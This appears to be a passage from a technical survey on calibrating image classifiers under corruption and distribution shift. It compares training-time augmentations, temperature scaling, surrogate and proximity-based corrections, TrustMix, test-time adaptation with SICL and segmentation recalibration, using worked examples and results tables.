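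$$u_j(c) = \frac{e^{-(c-\xi_j)^2/T}}{\sum_i e^{-(c-\xi_i)^2/T}}$$

A small $T$ makes the bins almost as sharp as ordinary ones.

Karandikar and colleagues use the name ECE for a measure with bins of equal size and squared gaps, which makes it a form of the RMS calibration error. On clean CIFAR-100, their losses reduced it by 82% compared with ordinary training, with a relative drop in accuracy of 0.7%. A network that has memorised its training set is both certain and right on those images, so it is already calibrated on them and the extra loss has little to correct. Karandikar and colleagues address this with a procedure they call interleaved training.

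They make a more cautious claim about distribution shift. Training losses that take calibration into account did better as a group than ordinary training followed by temperature scaling, but their own loss was not always the best. This is plausible, since these losses, like ordinary cross-entropy, are computed only on the training images.

### Why scores from different papers do not line up

AugMix's RMS error on CIFAR-10-C in its own paper (8.5%) is an average over four architectures, while PixMix's in the PixMix paper (3.7%) comes from a single network, so the two are not directly comparable. The papers' Wide ResNet results are not directly comparable either, because the AugMix paper uses a network with 40 layers and a width factor of 2, while the PixMix paper uses a width factor of 4, adds dropout and omits AugMix's consistency loss. With ordinary training, the two networks have similar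 classification errors on CIFAR-10-C (26.9% and 26.4%), but their RMS errors are 27.6% and 22.7%. This difference of 4.9 points is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *IPMix*, provide another comparison. IPMix keeps AugMix's design of several chains, random weights and a final blend with the original. Its chains contain ordinary image operations as well as blends with fractals, either over the whole picture or in a patch, some of them long and thin like a scar. The label does not change. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 180 passes through ImageNet, twice as many as in the PixMix paper. Here are the RMS errors on ImageNet-C from both papers, in percent:

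| Training | PixMix paper | IPMix paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Cutout | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| CutMix | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Mixup | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| AugMix | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| PixMix | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| IPMix | – | 7.1 |

Mixup is better calibrated than AugMix in the PixMix paper but worse in the IPMix paper. In the IPMix paper, IPMix's error is only 0.1 points lower than PixMix's, and it is higher than the error the PixMix paper reports for PixMix. The 0.1-point lead may be chance, because Huang and colleagues report spreads of 0.11 to 0.13 points over repeated runs of reduced versions of IPMix in an ablation. IPMix's lead is larger on ImageNet-R, where its RMS error was 7.0%, well below PixMix's 12.3% in the same table. Mixup's error in that table was 41.7%, so both papers show it failing on renditions.

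Huang and colleagues state that their training operations do not overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, but they list brightness as an operation, and brightness is one of the 15 standard corruptions. If they used brightness in training, the comparison slightly favours IPMix.

IPMix's RMS error of 2.8% on CIFAR-100 is almost certainly for clean images, because Huang and colleagues give 14.6% for ordinary training, which is exactly the PixMix paper's value for clean images. The comparable PixMix figure is therefore its clean score of 7.0%, not its best-known figure of 8.1%. The IPMix experiments include another case in which the more accurate option was worse calibrated. Of the arrangements of operations that Huang and colleagues tried, the one with the lowest classification error on corrupted images (27.4%) had an RMS error of 13.5%, while the one they adopted had a classification error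 of 28.1% and an RMS error of 3.8%.

### Newer networks

The results from 2019 to 2023 come from older convolutional networks. PixMix's ResNet-50 classifies 77.4% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, about nine percentage points less than the underconfident ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested in 2025. A training method that lowers confidence could worsen an underconfident network's calibration on clean images, so the rankings in these papers should be retested before they are applied to such networks.

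In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) report CIFAR-10-C results for DIRECTOR, a method that changes the network instead of the images. A transformer passes an image through a series of blocks, each of which normally outputs fixed numbers. DIRECTOR treats each block's output as a probability distribution and trains one small network to imitate all the blocks in sequence, so that uncertainty from early blocks carries through to the prediction. The small network has 2.7 million parameters, compared with 6.24 million in the original transformer.

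| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer Vision Transformer | 83.8% | 12.5 | 69.7% | 24.3 |
| With DIRECTOR | 85.7% | 9.7 | 68.9% | 22.3 |

The improvement under corruption is two points, with standard errors of 0.3 and 1.1 points over five runs, so the evidence for it is weak. Both networks are badly calibrated. The RMS error is never lower than the ECE for the same bins, so DIRECTOR's RMS error would be at least 22%. That minimum is about the same as the 23.0% of the ordinary networks from 2019 and far above AugMix's 8.5%.

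This does not mean that DIRECTOR is worse than the earlier methods, because Dao and colleagues used a very small transformer to compare ways of representing uncertainty, and its accuracy on clean images is about ten points below that of the 2019 networks. DIRECTOR could also be combined with AugMix or PixMix, since it changes the network and they change the training images. But the comparison shows that publication date is a poor guide to the score, since a 2026 network trained without strong augmentation can be as overconfident on corrupted images as one from 2019.

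## Recalibration after training and during deployment

AugMix and PixMix change how a network learns, so they cannot help a clinic that buys a finished classifier. The clinic can still recalibrate the classifier by correcting the confidences it outputs. Fitting a correction directly to images from the clinic's worn scanner would require labels, which the clinic does not have. Each method below therefore relies on an assumption about how blur, fog or noise affects the network's confidence and accuracy.

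### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials at $T = 1$ are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.74. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy doesn't change.

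The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise the cross-entropy on labelled images that the network has not trained on. Setting the derivative with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives a condition on the $n$ images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is the average logit expected under the network's own probabilities, and it falls as $T$ rises. Corruption lowers the left side because it makes the network wrong more often. If the logits stay as far apart as before, only a higher $T$ can make the two sides equal again, so a temperature fitted on clean images is too low for corrupted ones.

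Suppose a network with two classes always computes logits that differ by 3, which gives 95% confidence. On clean images it is right 90% of the time, and a temperature of 1.37 lowers the confidence to match. In fog, the logits still differ by 3 but the accuracy is 70%, so the right temperature is 3.54. If the temperature stays at 1.37, the network is overconfident by 20 points, compared with 25 points without any correction.

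The clean temperature still helps a little in this example, but if a network is underconfident on clean images, it can increase calibration error on corrupted ones. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, fitted temperatures on clean ImageNet photographs and tested them at corruption severity 5. For a ResNet-152, temperature scaling cut the ECE on clean images from 13.2 to 3.5 points but raised it on corrupted images from 4.0 to 18.3. For a Vision Transformer, the ECE fell from 5.8 to 3.4 points on clean images and rose from 2.8 to 10.1 on corrupted ones. Both networks were probably underconfident on clean images, like the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested. If so, their fitted temperatures would be below 1 and would raise confidence on every image, including corrupted ones. In Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, temperature scaling lowered the networks' median ECE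 under corruption.

### Fitting the correction on deliberately corrupted images

The right temperature depends on the corruption, so *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* uses a four-step procedure, Surrogate Adaptive Calibration, to prepare several temperatures in advance.

1. **Make the surrogate sets.** Take 5,000 labelled clean images and add five pixelated copies of the whole set, one for each severity. This gives six sets with known labels.
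2. **Fit a temperature on each set.**
3. **Record the mean confidence on each set**, before any correction.
4. **Match the new images.** Compute the network's mean confidence on a batch of unlabelled images, find the surrogate set with the closest mean, and use its temperature.

The method matches whole batches of images rather than single images, but a batch of 100 worked about as well as a full test set. A simpler variant, Surrogate Temperature Scaling, fits one temperature on all six sets together and needs no images from the new conditions.

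The method assumes that two sets of images with the same mean confidence need the same correction. Suppose the network has 77% mean confidence on one pixelated set and is right on 62% of it. A foggy batch with 78% mean confidence gets that set's temperature. The correction fits if the network is also right on about 62% of the foggy images, but if it is right on only 45%, about 17 points of overconfidence remain. If a batch is half clean images with 96% mean confidence and half badly damaged images with 60%, the average is again 78%, and the chosen temperature suits neither half.

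The paper tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. It left out pixelation, brightness, contrast and saturation because the networks had trained on images with similar changes. It plots the ECE under corruption but does not tabulate it. It reports that both variants beat ordinary temperature scaling and two rival methods at every severity, with the largest gains under strong corruption. In its ablation, however, the simpler variant calibrated worse than ordinary temperature scaling under mild corruption.

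The paper tabulates the ECE under two natural shifts, using a newly collected ImageNet test set and a set of black-and-white sketches. TransCal, one of the competing methods, reweights the clean images to resemble the new ones and fits a temperature on the reweighted images.

| Correction | New test set | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 22.3 |
| Temperature scaling, clean images | 4.8 | 16.1 |
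| One temperature for all six sets | 4.7 | 15.9 |
| Closest surrogate set | 4.4 | 10.7 |
| TransCal | 12.3 | 52.2 |

On the sketches, choosing the closest set cut the ECE by a third compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Pooling the sets hardly helped, so the benefit there came from the matching.

The matching can also fail completely. On Office-Home, a dataset of household objects in four visual styles, the paper tested 12 shifts from one style to another. In four of them, the adaptive method and ordinary temperature scaling gave the same ECE to two decimal places, so the adaptive method had almost certainly chosen the clean set. In one of the four, the ECE was 28 points. The network's confidence had evidently stayed high while its accuracy fell, and a method that uses only confidence cannot detect that.

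The paper tested how much the choice of pixelation mattered by building the surrogate sets from other corruptions in turn, always leaving the chosen one out of the test. The choice made little difference on CIFAR-10, but it mattered on ImageNet under strong corruption, and the paper recommends using a corruption of typical strength. The main results used pixelation according to the text but contrast according to a caption in the appendix, so it is uncertain which corruption they used.

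### Distance from familiar images

An image's position among the network's internal values may reveal damage that its confidence does not. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, measure how close an image $x$ is to its ten nearest neighbours $x_i$ in a held-out set:

$$D(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{dist}(x, x_i)\Bigr)$$

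The distance between images is measured using the values in the network's last hidden layer. An image's proximity is near 1 if it lies in a crowded region and near 0 if it is isolated.

For each of 504 pretrained ImageNet models, Xiong and colleagues paired low-proximity (isolated) images with high-proximity images that had similar confidence, and compared the accuracy of the two groups. The difference was statistically significant in over 80% of the models, and in 72% after correcting for the number of tests. Most models were less accurate on the isolated images, and the gap was larger in transformers than in convolutional networks. Temperature scaling barely reduced the gap. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot reduce it at all, because images with equal confidence before scaling still have equal confidence afterwards.

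This problem may not show up in ECE or RMS error, because overconfidence on isolated images can cancel underconfidence on the others, just as opposite errors cancel when different corruptions are pooled. Xiong and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at each proximity.

Their correction, ProCal, estimates the probability of a right answer from confidence $c$ and proximity $d$ together, using Bayes' rule:

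$$P(\text{correct} \mid c, d) = \frac{P(c, d \mid \text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}{P(c, d)}$$

Suppose the network is right on 80% of the held-out images, and a confidence of 90% with low proximity is twice as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. ProCal then corrects the 90% to 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 0.2), about 67%. A second version of ProCal handles methods that sort confidences into bins.

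ProCal needs labelled clean images and access to the hidden layer. It assumes that a foggy image is as unreliable as a clean image with the same confidence and proximity. Xiong and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing corrections on several datasets, including ImageNet-C, although their significance threshold of 10% is lenient.

Severe corruption could push images beyond almost all the held-out ones, where there is little data for the estimate. Corruption could also change proximity too little. Lehmann and colleagues found satellite encoders whose output hardly changed under corruption, and such an encoder would give a cloudy image much the same proximity as a clear one.

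### TrustMix

TrustMix also uses distance, but it specifies what the network should predict when an image is too unfamiliar. Ziomek and colleagues measure the Mahalanobis distance between an image and the average training image, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. They average this distance over several layers. A small function then converts this average into a trust value $t$ between 0 and 1 that never rises as the distance grows.

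With $z$ for the network's logits, TrustMix gives each class a mean and a variance:

$$\mu = t(\alpha z + \beta) + (1-t)\mu_0$$

$$\sigma^2 = t\rho^2 + (1-t)\sigma_0^2 + t(1-t)(\alpha z + \beta - \mu_0)^2$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the mean and variance of that class's logit over the training images, which serve as the fallback. The numbers α, β and ρ, and the trust function, come from minimising the cross-entropy on clean held-out images. The final probabilities are

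$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi^2}{8}\sigma^2}}\right)$$

so a class with an uncertain logit has less influence on the result.

For the same logits of 4, 1 and 0, with α = 1, β = ρ = 0, and a fallback with mean 1 and variance 4 for every class, the confidence is 94% with full trust. With $t = 0.5$, the means are 2.5, 1 and 0.5, the variances are 4.25, 2 and 2.25, and the confidence is 48%. With no trust, each class has a probability of one third.

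The trust function is fitted only on clean images, but it can still learn from them because some are more unusual than others. To test this explanation, Ziomek and colleagues removed the held-out images with the largest distances, which typically harmed results under shift much more than removing the same number at random. TrustMix therefore needs a labelled clean set that includes some unusual images, as well as a sample of training images and access to the hidden layers. It assumes that accuracy falls with distance under corruption much as it does among clean images. The evidence for this is moderate, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 between the distance and the network's cross-entropy on the three image datasets.

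The tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet used corruptions at severity 5, and Ziomek and colleagues fitted every method on clean images only. Density-aware calibration, a rival method from 2023, raises the temperature for images in sparse regions. These are the ECEs on corrupted images, in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

| Network | None | Temperature scaling | Density-aware | TrustMix |
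|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 25.3 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 28.8 | 22.5 | 27.3 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 33.2 | 18.5 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 2.8 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 4.0 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 6.9 |

Ziomek and colleagues write that TrustMix had the lowest ECE, or tied statistically with the best method, on every dataset and architecture. The ResNet-152 is an exception, because its ECE on corrupted images was clearly lower without correction. But TrustMix reduced its ECE on clean images from 13.2 points to 1.7, so it is the better compromise for a user who has both clean and corrupted images.

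On the CIFAR datasets, several differences between methods are within the margin of error. For example, with the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the 95% intervals are 19.2 ± 4.5 points for TrustMix and 22.5 ± 3.8 for temperature scaling. The ImageNet figures may be too low for every method because each ECE pools all the corruption types, with one chosen at random for each test image.

The results for log-likelihood are less favourable. Here is the average negative log-likelihood on the same corrupted images, which is the cross-entropy, so lower is better:

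| Network | None | Temperature scaling | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1.86 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 3.61 | 3.36 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 4.19 | 3.44 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 3.25 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 3.49 | 3.61 | 3.67 |

Temperature scaling did slightly better than TrustMix in all five rows, though only the ResNet-152 difference is clearly larger than the noise. Log-likelihood depends on how well the probabilities separate right from wrong answers, and on the probability of the true class even when the network does not choose it. TrustMix can therefore improve top-class calibration without making the full set of probabilities more useful. It can also change the predicted class, because each logit has its own variance, but the results tables do not include accuracy.

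Mixing the logits seems to matter. When Ziomek and colleagues instead mixed the Vision Transformer's probabilities with a uniform distribution, the ECE at severity 5 was 10.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the standard method. They name a badly chosen fallback as the method's main limitation. With 1,000 classes, the fallback gives each class a probability of roughly 0.1%, which is too low for a corrupted photograph that the network still classifies correctly half the time.

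### What these ECE values imply for the RMS error

With the same bins, and with both measures written as fractions, the RMS error is at least the ECE and at most its square root. On CIFAR-100 with the Wide ResNet, TrustMix has an ECE of 19.2 points, so its RMS error is between 19.2 and 43.8 points. Temperature scaling has an ECE of 22.5 points, so its RMS error is between 22.5 and 47.4. These ranges overlap, so the ECE does not determine which method has the lower RMS error. It would do so only if the square root of one method's ECE were below the other's ECE, and no two methods in the same row of the table meet this condition.

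A reliability diagram can narrow the range. If no bin has a gap larger than $g_{\max}$, then

$$\text{RMS error} \le \sqrt{\text{ECE} \times g_{\max}}$$

because each squared gap is at most $g_{\max}$ times the gap itself. With a largest gap of 40 points, TrustMix's upper limit in the example would fall from 43.8 to 27.7.

Every CIFAR network in the table still had an RMS calibration error of at least 16 points at corruption severity 5, whichever correction it used.

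### Networks that adapt while in use

Test-time adaptation updates the network itself as unlabelled images arrive. One simple form recomputes the averages that the network uses to normalise its internal values. According to *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Nado and others (2020) found that this improved accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C but lowered accuracy on the newly collected ImageNet test set.

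Other forms of adaptation also train some of the weights, usually by minimising the entropy of the predictions. With two classes, probabilities of 70% and 30% have an entropy of 0.61, while 90% and 10% have 0.33. The network can therefore lower its loss by becoming more confident, whether or not its answer is right. The same updates can make it more accurate, by adapting its features to noisy images, and also overconfident.

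In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with TENT, a common method of this kind. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the calibration error tripled from the start to the end of adaptation because the network grew more overconfident. In another test, they kept the network fixed and changed the corruption. The first and last 1,000 images both had an ECE of about 20%, but their reliability diagrams were very different, so one temperature would not have suited both.

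Their own method, Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood (SICL), replaces the softmax confidence with a test of stability. It treats the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an early layer as the image's "style", and the remaining pattern as its "content". For each image, SICL does the following.

1. It adds random noise to the style 20 times and records the share of runs in which the predicted class stays the same, $\gamma_{\text{style}}$.
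2. It adds noise to the content 20 times and records the same share, $\gamma_{\text{content}}$.
3. It sets the confidence to $\gamma_{\text{style}}(1 - \gamma_{\text{content}})$.

If the prediction stays the same under 18 of the 20 style changes and differs under 18 of the 20 content changes, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The content term lowers the confidence of networks that have collapsed during adaptation. A network that predicts "dog" for every image keeps that prediction under every style change, but also under every content change, so its confidence is zero.

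Nam and colleagues tested five adaptation methods at severity 5. The images came either with one corruption at a time or in a stream that switched between corruptions. PseudoCal fits a temperature on artificial examples made with Mixup. These are the results for a ResNet-50 adapted with TENT, with ECE in percentage points:

| Images | Accuracy | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, PseudoCal | ECE, SICL |
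|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, one corruption | 77.1% | 22.7 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, changing | 77.2% | 12.9 | 17.1 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, one corruption | 52.7% | 9.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, changing | 45.7% | 51.7 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption | 36.3% | 23.9 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet-C, changing | 37.5% | 23.9 | 10.7 | 8.9 |

In the first row, the adapted network classified 77.1% of heavily corrupted images correctly, so its mean confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 22.9 points. With temperature scaling, its ECE was 22.7. If that error came from overconfidence, the network assigned almost 100% confidence to nearly every answer, including the wrong ones.

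Nam and colleagues report that SICL had the lowest ECE in 63 of 72 comparisons. For the changing stream on CIFAR-100-C, its ECE was 6.6%, compared with 51.7% for temperature scaling. This difference is large enough to imply that SICL also had a lower RMS error, because RMS error over the same bins lies between the ECE and its square root. SICL's RMS error was therefore at most 25.7%, while temperature scaling's was at least 51.7%.

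There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The ECE is an average over test batches, and small batches add noise. In a batch of 64 images, a calibrated network with 70% confidence on every image would have an average gap of about 4.6 points between confidence and accuracy by chance. The table also seems to contain copying errors. Temperature scaling has the same ECE on ImageNet-C in both streams for 10 of the 12 combinations of network and adaptation method, even though the accuracies differ.

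SICL needs no labels or training data, but it does need access to the early layers and 40 extra passes through most of the network for each image. It assumes that corruption changes style and that the correct class depends on content. Blur and pixelation also destroy detail, so a network may mistake a blurred wolf for a dog in all 20 style tests and get a high confidence. An easy picture whose predicted class survives only half of the content changes gets a confidence of at most 50%. Stability under noise may be a good sign of correctness, but the formula does not ensure that the confidence matches how often the network is right.

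### Recalibrating segmentation networks

In segmentation, a bad correction can change the predicted outline of a tumour or a road as well as the network's confidence. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, using brain scans, aerial photographs of roads and street scenes from Cityscapes. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of five networks and fitted the corrections on 50 labelled images.

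Matrix scaling, a more flexible version of temperature scaling, multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant for each class. One of its two weaknesses is that its result can depend on an arbitrary offset shared by all the logits. The logits (2, 0) and (5, 3) both give 88% confidence, because adding 3 to every logit does not change the softmax output. A matrix that halves the second logit leaves the first pair at 88% but changes the other to (5, 1.5), which gives 97%. In segmentation networks, this offset varies from pixel to pixel. Requiring every row of the matrix to have the same sum removes this dependence on the offset.

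Matrix scaling's other weakness is that it can change which class has the highest probability. Kirscher and colleagues therefore also designed class-specific corrections that never change the predicted class. The results below are for clean Cityscapes images. The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Correction | Dice score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 5.8 |
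| Temperature scaling | 79.4% | 1.2 |
| Matrix scaling | 73.4% | 4.5 |
| Matrix scaling with equal row sums | 72.8% | 3.4 |
| Class-specific, keeps the predicted class | 79.4% | 3.8 |

Matrix scaling changed the predicted class of 3.8% of the pixels. About half of these changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 30% did the reverse. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in this table and cannot change the segmentation.

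No correction was best on all three datasets, and on the brain scans the result depended on the measure. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 34.0 to 0.7 points, but error rose from 9.6 to 16.7 on a measure that weights every confidence bin equally. Easy background fills most of a scan and dominates the ECE. It would also dominate the RMS calibration error, which weights bins by size too. A low value of either is therefore weak evidence that confidence is well calibrated at the edge of a tumour.

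Kirscher and colleagues then tested the corrections on corrupted Cityscapes images. They report that the differences between corrections seen on clean images persisted and often grew as the corruption increased. A correction can still outperform the others while its own calibration error rises. The finding favours corrections that are unaffected by the arbitrary offset and, where the outlines matter, those that cannot change the predicted class.
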